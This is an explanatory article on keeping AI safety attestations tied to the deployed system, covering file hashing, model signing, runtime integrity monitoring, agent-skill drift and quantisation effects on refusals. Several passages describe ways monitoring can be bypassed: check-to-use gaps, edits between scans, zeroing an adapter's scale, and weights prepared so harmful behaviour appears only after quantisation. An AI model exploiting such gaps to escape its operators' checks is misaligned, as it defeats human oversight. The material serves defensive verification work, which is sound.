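# Detecting changes in deployed AI models and deciding when a safety attestation must be renewed

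## What does a safety attestation claim, and what can change after it is made?

A safety attestation is a dated, signed statement that someone evaluated an identified AI system and found it to have a stated property, such as refusing to help with cyberattacks or treating job applicants alike regardless of sex. Both developers and outside auditors issue attestations, and other people rely on them for months without repeating the tests. For instance, employers in New York City must commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year, as Facchini notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026).

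Engineers routinely rely on old tests, which works because the tested object stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the safety argument for an aircraft or a railway stays largely the same after engineers validate the design, until the next design change or certification. AI systems change more often and less visibly. Companies build them on models that other companies maintain and can alter without notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns, based on expert judgement rather than a measured rate, that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

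Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about deliveries and returns, looks up orders, and hands difficult complaints to a person. Its model is open-weight, meaning its developer published the trained parameters for anyone to download, and the retailer runs it on rented servers. On 1 March, an outside evaluator makes 2,000 attempts to get the assistant to reveal another customer's address or order history. Six succeed, a rate of 0.3%. The same day, the evaluator signs an attestation that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed.

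### Two assertions in one statement

In June, a new customer wants to know whether the attestation covers the assistant now running. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits any claim of this kind into two assertions. The substantive assertion is that some configuration was evaluated and had property P. The referential assertion is that the system people now reach under the same name is that configuration.

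Either assertion can be wrong on its own. If the evaluator's 2,000 attempts were weak, the substantive assertion was wrong from the start, even if nobody has changed the assistant since. If the retailer swapped the model in April, the finding of 1 March may still be correct, but it describes a system that is no longer in use.

Ristea and Mavroudis define what it takes for a claim to refer to a specific system. An identifier is a handle for a system, such as a product name, a version number or a file's hash. A resolution maps an identifier to a configuration, which includes every component that may materially affect the tested behaviour. The context is the period, group of users or set of countries in which someone wants to use the claim. A resolution is stable for an identifier over a context when every observation in that context leads to the same configuration. A claim is bound when its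 resolution is stable over the context and leads to a configuration that exists. Otherwise it is unbound. An unbound claim may still be true of whatever the evaluator tested, but a later reader cannot reliably identify that system.

In symbols, let I be the set of identifiers and S the set of configurations, and let ⊥ stand for "leads nowhere".

- A resolution is a mapping r : I → S ∪ {⊥}.
- stable(r, i, C) holds when there is one s in S ∪ {⊥} such that r(i; c) = s for every observation c in the context C.
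- A claim about the system identified by i, for use in C, is bound when stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥.

The condition r(i) ≠ ⊥ excludes retired models. Without it, a name that always returns an error would count as stable even though it refers to nothing. The context matters just as much. If the retailer tries a new system prompt on one visitor in twenty, the claim of 1 March stays bound for the other nineteen but not for visitors as a whole.

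Facchini uses the term temporal validity for the period during which an audit result still describes what the identifier returns. Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can end this period. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes its delivery, for example through new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. After either change, the attestation's claim is no longer tied to what the identifier returns. A year after Facchini audited four models in September 2025, none was both reachable by the same route and behaving as recorded.

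Ristea and Mavroudis require the same configuration for stability, yet they count a resolution as unstable only when the identifier leads to "materially" different configurations. Suppose the retailer replaces a failed processor with a newer one. If the configuration must be strictly the same, the attestation no longer covers the system. If only material differences count, the claim can still be bound, but somebody must already know that the new processor makes no difference to leaks, which is a question about behaviour. The two assertions are therefore less separate than the definitions suggest. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to specify the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version and the safety configuration, with clear criteria for a material change, but they concede that the field has no consensus on those criteria.

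### Proof of what is running

Security engineers use the word "attestation" in a different sense, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists both meanings in its *attestation* entry. In security, attestation means that a chip stores and signs hashes of the software it has loaded, so that a remote party can verify what is running. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Brundage and colleagues call this process "hardware attestation", which distinguishes it from a safety attestation.

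The assurance meaning of "attestation" comes from the international vocabulary for certification and inspection. Someone decides that a thing fulfils specified requirements and issues a statement saying so. According to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reprints the definition, this statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. ISO (2020) added "expiry" and "restoration" as defined terms when it revised the vocabulary.

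Hardware attestation can establish that a particular file is loaded, but not whether the model in that file gives out addresses. The evaluator's finding concerns leaks, but only a name ties it to the running system. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) link the test result to the loaded file. They run the safety test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot look into or tamper with, and publish a signed record that ties hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. When a user later sends a prompt, another sealed environment loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the record, and stops if the two differ.

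Someone still has to check which file the hash belongs to. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed copy of a small Llama model because of memory limits, and their protocol lets a provider serve the full model based on a test of the copy. The signed chain proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. On a standard knowledge exam, the copy scored 51.4% and the full-precision model scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to precision and context size.

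### The parts of a deployed system

The retailer's assistant is a good deal more than a model.

| Part | What it does | Stored file, or assembled per request? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training, which turn input into predictions | File |
| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that specialise the model | File; some servers choose one per request |
| Tokeniser | Cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens | File |
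| Chat template | Joins instructions and messages into one sequence, with markers for each speaker | File, applied afresh to every request |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions | File, often with blanks that software fills in per request |
| Retrieval index | A searchable store of documents | Files; software picks passages per request |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of the functions the model can call | File, inserted per request; the functions themselves run elsewhere |
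| Safety classifiers | Separate models that screen inputs and outputs | Files |
| Sampling settings | Rules for choosing among likely next tokens | Defaults in a file; a request can override them |
| Serving code | The programs that receive requests and run the model | Files |
| Hardware | The processors that do the arithmetic | Not a file; software assigns a machine per request |

Nearly every row includes a file, but the serving code assembles the text that the model works on for each request. When a customer types a question, the code fills in the date and the customer's name in the system prompt, searches the index, adds the passages it finds, the tool definitions and the conversation so far, and runs everything through the chat template and the tokeniser. The resulting sequence exists only for that request. A single reply may involve several such sequences. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes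 a typical company system as making separate model calls, each with its own prompt, to run a safety check, classify the customer's intent, rewrite the query, write the answer and format it.

Some of the files are easy to overlook, including the one that holds the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models derived from the same base model that need different markers around a user's message, and the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. The template may not have its own file, since the import rules in AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* also let a developer embed it in the tokeniser's configuration.

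A model's files may not determine its sampling settings. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* gives a default temperature of 0.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and locates it in a configuration file. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token. But in the serving software that Modular documents, a value sent with the request overrides the file, and a value missing from the file falls back to the software's own default. An upgrade of the serving software could therefore change the temperature while every model file stays the same.

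Tools and documents can change while their descriptions stay the same. *REGAL* (2026) uses the term "tool drift" for cases where a tool's code and the definition given to the model develop separately. At the retailer, a programmer might extend the order-lookup function to return the delivery address along with the order's status. The definition file's hash would stay the same, but the assistant could now leak addresses. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a faulty data pipeline that refreshes a legal assistant's document index with outdated case law. Because the index has no version record, nobody notices until the assistant cites superseded rulings.

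Even the number of other customers online affects a model's output. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, so rounding gives slightly different results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying answers even at temperature zero.

Inventories of such parts are becoming standard. The G7 (2026) published minimum contents for an AI "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a piece of software. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), these include component identifiers and hash values. Hashes work well for files, but less well for a sequence that the serving code builds for one customer and then discards. The retailer can make a full inventory only because it runs the model itself. If it rented the model by name from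 a provider, it could not see the weights, the serving code or the hardware.

### Four kinds of change

Artefact-level drift is a difference between the files now deployed and the files that the evaluator tested. In April an engineer adds an instruction to the system prompt to be more forthcoming about deliveries, and the prompt's hash no longer matches the one from 1 March. The weights change only when somebody replaces them, because deployed language models do not learn from their users. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would follow if they did. Every conversation could alter the weights, so the deployed model could begin to diverge from the one the claim describes as soon as the first customer used it.

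Behaviour-level drift is a difference between the system's current outputs and its outputs when attested, on the same inputs. Detecting it takes statistics because a language model's answers to the same question can vary. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples from that probability distribution. An unaltered assistant might therefore leak 6 times in 2,000 attempts one day and 9 times the next.

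Suppose the evaluator repeats the attempts on 1 June and 14 succeed. In a hypothesis test, the evaluator calculates the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, and reports a change only if that probability is below a threshold fixed beforehand, commonly 5%. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 and 14 is about 11%, so the evaluator could not report a change, although the true leak rate may well have doubled.

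*RADE* (2026) offers a simpler measure for systems whose outcomes fall into a few types, such as answering, abstaining or handing over to a person:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁ and g₂ are the outcomes that two successive versions choose for a request x, so D is the share of requests for which the versions choose different outcomes. A value above zero is not in itself a failure, because the update may be an improvement. D does not detect changes in wording or content when the outcome type stays the same. It also needs careful interpretation when outputs are random. If the assistant hands a borderline complaint to a person half the time, two runs of the same version will produce different outcomes for that complaint half the time.

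*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reserves "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can violate what an application expects. The wider sense is more useful for attestations, because whether a change occurred and whether it does harm are separate questions. The paper also points out that an outsider can infer little about the cause of a change, which could be new weights, a revised safety policy, a change in the serving system or ordinary randomness.

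Data drift can make an attestation lose its value while it is still bound. Data drift is a change in the inputs the system receives, or in which answers are correct. In May the retailer starts selling in Portugal, and a fifth of the messages arrive in Portuguese, whereas all 2,000 attempts on 1 March were in English. No file has changed, and the old inputs still produce the same outputs, but the evaluator has no evidence about how the assistant responds to the Portuguese messages.

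Context change happens outside the system, through better attack methods or a new use. In July somebody posts a way of phrasing requests that gets addresses out of assistants like this one far more often than anything the evaluator tried in March. Anyone who has read the post can now get a stranger's address, but the retailer can recompute every hash and rerun all 2,000 attempts without finding a problem.

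## How can an operator tell that a model's files have changed?

To notice that a file has changed, the retailer needs a record of what it contained on 1 March. That record can be a full copy or a hash, which is far smaller. A large model's weights can take up more than 100 gigabytes, and comparing two copies means reading both. SHA-256, the most common hash for model files, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which programs display as 64 characters.

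### From seven files to one hash

On 1 March the evaluator hashes each file that helps determine what the assistant does and records each file's path next to its hash in a manifest. The manifest includes the paths because, if it held only hashes, someone could swap the names of the live system prompt and an old draft, and the list would contain the same values as before.

The table shows a manifest of seven files before and after the engineer's one-line edit to the system prompt in April. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

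| File | Contents | 1 March | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 9c41 | 9c41 |
| tokenizer.json | Tokeniser | 2f7b | 2f7b |
| chat_template.jinja | Chat template | e05d | e05d |
| generation_config.json | Default sampling settings | 71aa | 71aa |
| system_prompt.txt | System prompt | b83e | **4d16** |
| tools.json | Tool definitions | 06cf | 06cf |
| classifier.safetensors | Safety classifier | da92 | da92 |
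| Root hash | Stands for all seven | 5e70 | **c3f8** |

If a file hash changes, the root hash changes too. The simplest way to get a root hash is to hash the text of the manifest. The alternative is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses Merkle trees for models and datasets. Let H be the hash function, h₁ to h₇ the file hashes in the table's order, p a padding value that makes the number of hashes even, and ‖ the joining of two strings end to end.

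- First level: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), h₇ₚ = H(h₇ ‖ p)
- Second level: h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), h₅₆₇ₚ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇ₚ)
- Root: H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇ₚ)

The system prompt is the fifth file, so the edit changes h₅, h₅₆, h₅₆₇ₚ and the root. The other 11 values stay the same, and someone comparing the two trees from the root down reaches the edited file in three steps. This saves almost no work with seven files, but it becomes useful inside a huge weights file, where Gan and Ghodsi's software can compute a hash for each layer of the model. After fine-tuning, an operator can confirm that only the intended layers changed.

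If the evaluator writes the root hash into the attestation, the attestation refers to specific bytes instead of a product name. Anyone who has the files can then recompute the root hash and check whether they are the files the evaluator tested.

Hashes also expose the opposite mistake, in which two names lead to the same content. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) describes a study of Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from many stages of training. The study's software required different snapshots to have different hashes, and it stopped on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where files labeled "standard" were exact copies of files from a separate version of the model. The files had plausible sizes and loaded without errors, so only the hashes would have revealed the mix-up.

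### Who signs the manifest?

A manifest stored with the files is enough to detect an honest engineer's edit. But an intruder who can replace the system prompt can also replace the manifest, so the manifest must be signed with a key kept elsewhere. For a safety attestation, the evaluator should hold that key, because an operator who held it could sign a new manifest after every edit and still pass every check.

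The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for such signatures, OpenSSF Model Signing, in June 2025. A single signature file lists every file in the bundle with its hash, and the signature covers the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature file is separate from the model, so nobody has to repackage the weights. The accompanying program, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list.

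Signers can use an ordinary key or certificate, or they can use Sigstore, a service that removes the need to guard a long-lived key. The signer logs in with, for example, a Google or GitHub account and receives a short-lived certificate tied to that identity. Sigstore then records the signing in a public log whose entries cannot be changed or removed. A company that monitors the log can discover if someone else has signed a model in its name.

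A valid signature does not prove that a file is the one the operator meant to deploy. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can supply an older version, or another model by the same signer, and the signature will still verify. Kliukovkin recommends stating the expected hash in the deployment's configuration, or at least requiring a particular model name and version as well as a particular signer. The system must also not start if the signature is missing, because anyone who can replace the model can delete the signature stored next to it.

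The signature protects only the files on the list. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), deployers commonly sign the weights or the software package but leave out templates and configuration files, which they treat as ordinary editable code. The paper's attack works through those unsigned files and fails if the deployer signs the whole bundle and checks it when the model runs. If only the weights were signed, the retailer's April edit would go unnoticed.

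Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes signing on Google's model hub Kaggle as an experiment with a prototype. In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand when they served a model. Nobody appears to have published the share of all models that are signed, but signing rates in ordinary software give some reason to expect it to be low. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.9 billion commits, the recorded changes to software projects, and found signatures on 17.6%. Only 0.02% of the signed commits used the family of signatures that includes Sigstore's.

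### Claims tied to exact bytes

A signed manifest identifies files but doesn't include information about their training or testing. In-toto, a format for signed statements about software, can include this information. Each in-toto statement has a subject, which lists names and hashes, and a predicate, which holds the claim. For the retailer's assistant, the subject would contain the root hash 5e70, and the predicate would record 2,000 attempts, six successes and the date. The April edit changed the root hash to c3f8, so nobody can pass the statement off as a claim about the new system.

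OpenSSF's signature format wraps its file list in an in-toto statement, but as of version 1.1.1 of the program, the developers described storing information about the model there as a plan. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose broader claims in a position paper, *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. Their training claims cover the datasets, code, software versions and settings behind a model, and their release claims cover its file format, security scans and a summary of tests. A gate checks these claims before a model enters a company's systems, then admits, quarantines or blocks it. They have planned an evaluation but not yet carried it out, and they accept that such a gate cannot reliably catch a hidden backdoor in the weights. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, defines signed records for training data, weights and compression, but leaves verifying behaviour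 out of scope.

These schemes depend on people running the signed file. Developers sign the full-precision weights, but many people run a quantised copy, in which someone (usually a third party) has rounded the weights to about four bits each so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature proves only who published it. To show that the copy was made faithfully from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

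Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular quantised format, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it under their protocol. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, so the missing information was mostly about the software build. These details matter because the same conversion program, run on the same weights, produced different bytes on an Apple processor and an Intel-type processor for three of four quantised types. The two machines rounded some intermediate results differently. One compiler setting removed the difference, with no measurable loss of quality in the model they tested. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai used that setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the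 model, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

The retailer should have the evaluator hash the quantised file that the server loads. If an engineer later repeats the quantisation on a new laptop, the hash may change even though nobody meant to alter the model.

### Checks at download and at load

An operator can first check a model's files while downloading them. Kliukovkin measured how much time this adds on KServe, a widely used program for running models on clusters of servers. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model during a 37-minute download added less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash faster than the data arrived. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a download check used while training a model on computers around the world. Each computer that generated training examples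 hashed its copy of the latest weights. If the hash was wrong, it discarded the copy and moved on to the next version.

A model file can be changed after it passes its check and before the model server loads it. Typically, one program opens the file, hashes it and closes it, and the model server then opens the same path and reads the file again. Someone can replace the contents between the two reads, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In Kliukovkin's design, the checked files sit in a folder that other programs on the same server may be able to change, and if only the model server crashes and restarts, it reads them again without a new check. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, identify a further gap after the file has been read. The main processor hashes the data, which must then travel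 to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

One way to close the first gap is to read the file only once. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reads each file into memory, hashes those bytes and passes the same bytes to the software that runs the model, without opening the path again. Gan and Ghodsi address the second gap by hashing the weights on the GPU itself, up to 269 times faster than their comparison method on the main processor. A third approach is to make the file unchangeable. Linux's *fs-verity* feature, described in the kernel documentation, builds a Merkle tree for a file, makes the file read-only and checks every later read against the tree, so that a read of altered data fails.

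Even large companies can omit a hash check on individual model files. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined the models that Apple ships with its operating systems. Apple seals the system volume as a whole, but the researchers found no check on individual model files. Once they suspended the seal, which takes full administrator rights, the system ran any altered weights that were in a valid format. A hash check at load would have caught every altered file they tried.

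### Watching the files afterwards

A model server may run for weeks after it loads its files. During that time, a file integrity monitoring program can compare the files' hashes with a stored baseline and report any differences.

An operator can detect changed files by scanning them on a schedule. Wazuh's *Basic configuration options*, the manual of an open-source security monitor, gives a default interval of 12 hours and shows how to shorten it to 15 minutes. If a change is equally likely at any moment, the average delay before a scan finds it is half the interval, which is six hours with the default and 7.5 minutes with the shorter setting. A scan can also miss a change. Suppose the scans run at 6:00 and 18:00, and an engineer replaces the assistant's system prompt at 9:00 and restores it at 17:00. Both scans find the original hash, even though the assistant ran on an untested prompt for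 eight hours.

The size of the weights limits how often they can be scanned. On Kliukovkin's machine, a separate pass over 140 gigabytes took about 20 minutes, so a scan every 15 minutes could not finish before the next was due. Scanning the system prompt and tool definitions takes a fraction of a second, but Wazuh scans all its files at the same interval.

The operating system can instead notify the monitor as soon as a program writes to a file. Wazuh's *File integrity monitoring* recommends this real-time mode for critical directories. Real-time mode reduces the delay to almost nothing, but notifications can go missing. On Linux, programs can get them through an interface called inotify. Its queue can overflow and lose events, and watching a folder does not include its subfolders (Linux man-pages, 2010). It also does not report changes that another computer makes on a shared network drive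 (Kerrisk, *inotify.7*). If the retailer keeps its weights on such a drive and a colleague overwrites them from another machine, only a scan will detect the change. Real-time monitoring for the small text files and a daily scan of everything would be a sensible combination.

Neither method establishes which version the assistant is using. A server that reads the system prompt only at start-up keeps using the old text after the file changes, so the alarm comes before any change in behaviour. A more dangerous case occurs when an engineer restores the correct file but forgets to restart the server. The engineer then sees matching hashes while the server is still using the altered prompt.

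### Measuring files as programs open them

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes a file at the moment a program opens it, which ties the record more closely to use. The procedure in IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* has three steps. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether a policy rule covers the file. If so, it hashes the contents. It then adds the hash to a log and "extends" a register in the TPM, a small security chip:

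new register value = H(old register value ‖ new measurement)

Software can extend this register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and only a hardware restart clears it. To check the log, a verifier starts from the initial value, applies the formula to each entry in turn and compares the result with the register. If someone has removed or altered an entry, the values differ. The chip can also sign the register's value for use in hardware attestation.

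IMA would have logged the hash of the altered system prompt that an engineer tried out between two scans, as soon as the server read the file. It would not have recorded the return to the original, because by default the kernel skips any hash it has already logged. The log therefore shows that a program opened an untested file, but it doesn't reliably show how long the file was in use.

IMA can also block access to a file whose hash or signature is wrong. If IMA checks stored hashes under a policy that allows editing, the kernel updates the stored hash whenever a program changes the file, so the April prompt would pass. If IMA checks signatures, the edited file fails until someone with the private key signs it again.

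Operators have to choose the right files to measure. Linux-IMA Wiki describes an early default policy that covered programs, shared code libraries and files read by the administrator account. That policy would not cover weights and prompts that a server reads under an ordinary account, so the retailer would need to add a rule for them. Re-measuring a changed file also depends on the file system keeping a version counter.

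### Agents, skills and remote tools

Companies change the files discussed so far every few weeks or months. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools, depends on files that change much more often. Many agents use skills, which are folders containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the model reads SKILL.md every time it invokes the skill. An edit can therefore take effect without a restart or reinstallation.

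*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the history of skills in public code repositories. At least 40% of the sampled files had changed since their creation, and the typical gap between versions of those files was under three days. Of the 2,608 skills whose first and last versions differed, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. Of the commits that revised a skill, 29% also changed the agent's general configuration, compared with 10% of other commits. Much of that difference arose because skill revisions tend to be large commits. Among commits of similar size, the figures were 23% and 18.5%. A team that deploys the latest version of every skill could find its manifest out of date within a week.

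Ordinary software keeps track of fast-changing components with a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of each one. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats*, authors publish skills without lockfiles. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile that records a SHA-256 hash for each skill, which the installer checks. A check at installation cannot catch later edits, including edits by the agent itself, which may have permission to write to its own folders. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) therefore proposes that a skill stay fixed for the whole session once the agent has loaded it. Any attempt to modify it would need a person's approval and be logged with the hashes before and after.

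Cisco's *Drift detection* describes DefenseClaw, a tool that already monitors such files. For each skill or plugin, it stores a hash of the whole folder, separate hashes of the configuration files and dependency lists, and the web and network addresses that appear in the code. On later scans, it reports which of these changed. If someone edits a script so that it contacts an unfamiliar website, the operator sees a new address as well as a changed hash. The tool also repeats its security scan and reports new or more severe findings. It raises an alert about a changed skill but does not repeat the installation check.

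After a DefenseClaw scan reports a difference, it stores the current state as the new baseline. The tool therefore reports each change only once, and if an operator overlooks the alert, later scans won't show that change. Twenty small edits would produce twenty small alerts but no comparison with the skill that the evaluator tested. An operator who relies on an attestation has to keep the attested manifest separately and compare against it.

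Remote tools are harder to monitor. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), under which a server run by another company sends the agent a description of each tool it offers. For these servers, DefenseClaw stores the server's address and its entry in the agent's own configuration, neither of which changes when the other company rewrites a description. The security scan might flag the new text if it looks malicious, but a harmless-looking rewrite could pass unnoticed. An operator can detect such rewrites by saving and hashing the descriptions received at each connection, although this does not show whether the code on the other company's server has changed.

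### Changes that leave every hash intact

File checks do not detect changes made only in memory. IMA's documentation excludes attacks that alter a program's memory after it has opened the file, and *BadEngram* (2026) states the same limit for its signed manifest. Its check found exactly the six blocks of weights that the researchers had altered on disk, but it would have missed the same alteration in a running model. It would also have missed a file that was already malicious when the developer signed it.

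Settings supplied at run time can matter as much as the weights. *Bilateral Protection* gives the formula for a model with an adapter:

f(h) = W₀h + λB(Ah)

Here h is the input to a layer, W₀ holds the original weights, A and B are the adapter's weights, and λ sets how strongly the adapter acts. In the paper's setup, λ is 2. If a start-up option sets it to 0, the adapter has no effect, although every file on disk still has the right hash. The paper's loader therefore checks λ along with the files. If the retailer had used an adapter to train its assistant to withhold addresses, setting λ to 0 would remove the effect of that training. The retailer can reduce the risk by writing its start-up options to a file and adding the file to the manifest, but it needs a separate log for settings that arrive with each request.

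The same file can also have different effects in different software. Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that a skill can list the tools it may use. Anthropic's Claude Code uses this list, but its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, ignores it. Moving an unchanged skill from Claude Code to the Agent SDK can therefore give the agent more tools than the skill's author intended. Li et al. also note that a skill's instructions may send the agent to a web page, which the page's owner can change at any time.

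Finally, a manifest can be incomplete. Someone may add a file that the server loads automatically, so a checker should reject unlisted files as well as altered and missing ones, as the one in *BadEngram* does. The seven-file manifest also leaves out the assistant's retrieval index, because the retailer updates its help pages every night and each update would change the root hash. The retailer could keep that manifest stable by recording the index in a second one, with a new dated entry each night. If the assistant then gave out an address in May, the retailer could at least establish which documents it had been using.

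## Does a changed file mean changed behaviour, and can behaviour change when the files do not?

The April edit to the retailer's system prompt changed the root hash, so the engineer knew a file had changed. Nobody could tell from the hash alone whether the assistant had started giving out more addresses. Files and behaviour can each change or stay the same, and all four combinations occur in practice.

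| | Measured behaviour stays the same | Measured behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Files change | Somebody saves the same weights again, or splits them across a different number of files. Some 5- to 8-bit copies refuse harmful requests about as often as the original. | Some 4-bit copies refuse harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often. A new line in a system prompt makes a coding assistant worse. |
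| Files stay the same | A server that always adds numbers in the same order gives 1,000 identical answers to one question. | An ordinary server gives 80 different answers in 1,000 tries. A provider sends requests to the wrong servers. |

In this section, "files" means the seven files listed in the manifest of 1 March, which include the weights and the system prompt but not the serving code. "Behaviour" means whatever an evaluator measured, such as a refusal rate. It doesn't mean the model's output probabilities, because almost any change to the weights shifts those a little.

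### New bytes, same model

Many open models come in a format called safetensors. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor (a grid of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), followed by the numbers. The header can also hold free-text notes, such as details of the program that saved the file. Correcting a typo in a note changes the file's hash, but the server still loads the same numbers.

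Re-saving a model can also change its file hashes without changing any weights, because a newer version of a program may write the tensors in a different order. Re-sharding, which splits the weights across a different number of files, has the same effect. If an engineer repacks 140 gigabytes of weights from 28 files into 10, none of the weights hashes on the manifest will match the new files, although every weight is the same.

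An operator can avoid these false alarms by hashing the tensors separately from their packaging. For each tensor, a program computes

t = H(name ‖ number type ‖ shape ‖ values)

It then sorts the results by tensor name and hashes the list. The final hash stays the same after re-sharding, reordering or an edit to the notes. But it changes if a program merges three tensors into one for speed, or stores a grid with its rows and columns swapped, even when the model's calculations give the same results.

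A tensor hash can also miss important edits. GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, keeps the tokeniser and usually the chat template in the file's metadata, so an operator who hashed only the tensors would miss a rewritten template. It is better to record both the file hash and the tensor hash. If only the file hash changes, the operator knows that the weights are intact and can compare the old and new headers to find the edit.

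### Rounded weights

Quantisation changes nearly every weight because it rounds them all to fewer bits. People usually check the quantised model with a benchmark, and by that measure quantisation does little harm. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on four sets of questions and found that accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points.

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantisation, it gets 15 of those wrong but corrects 15 of its earlier mistakes. It still scores 80%, although 3% of its answers have flipped. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counted such flips across many models and quantisation methods. Accuracy usually stayed within 1% of the original, yet all but one of the methods produced a significant number of flips. Even Llama 2 70B, a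 large model for its time, flipped on 3% to 8% of questions when quantised to four bits. Some answers also flip without compression, so *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) measures this background rate by rerunning the original model with other batch sizes and question orders.

When a model writes text, each choice of a next token can flip. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Each copy and its original predicted the next token from exactly the same preceding text. Felicio compared the share of flipped choices with total variation, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions p and q over the possible next tokens v:

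TV = ½ Σᵥ |p(v) − q(v)|

Suppose a customer asks for a neighbour's address, and the original model gives "cannot" a 52% probability of being the next token and "can" 48%. In the quantised copy, the probabilities are 49% and 51%. The total variation is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, and the most likely token has flipped. If "cannot" had started at 90%, the same shift would have left it the most likely token. Averaged over many positions, the flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. At two bits per weight, simple rounding flipped the most likely token in 94% to 100% of cases.

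Developers more often report a different measure, KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small shift and is harder to compare across texts. Felicio compared pairs of copies that came from different models or texts and had clearly different flip rates. The copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of these pairs and the lower total variation in 1%.

Even if only 1% of token choices flipped, each independently, 63% of 100-token replies would contain at least one flip. Many flips only replace one harmless phrase with another, and Felicio did not measure how flips affect finished answers.

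*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured both quality and refusals in 51 combinations of six models and various quantisation formats. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while quality improved or fell by less than two points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for rounding weights to four bits. With GPTQ, Llama 3.2 3B kept exactly the same quality score, but its refusal rate fell by 21 points. In GGUF copies with five to eight bits per weight, refusal rates differed from the originals by less than three points.

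The models in that study had at most about 7 billion parameters, and another language model judged their replies. A second, stronger judge relabelled 11,470 of the replies and agreed with the first on 90%. All nine cases remained after the relabelling. Kadadekar also cites earlier work showing that someone can prepare weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation.

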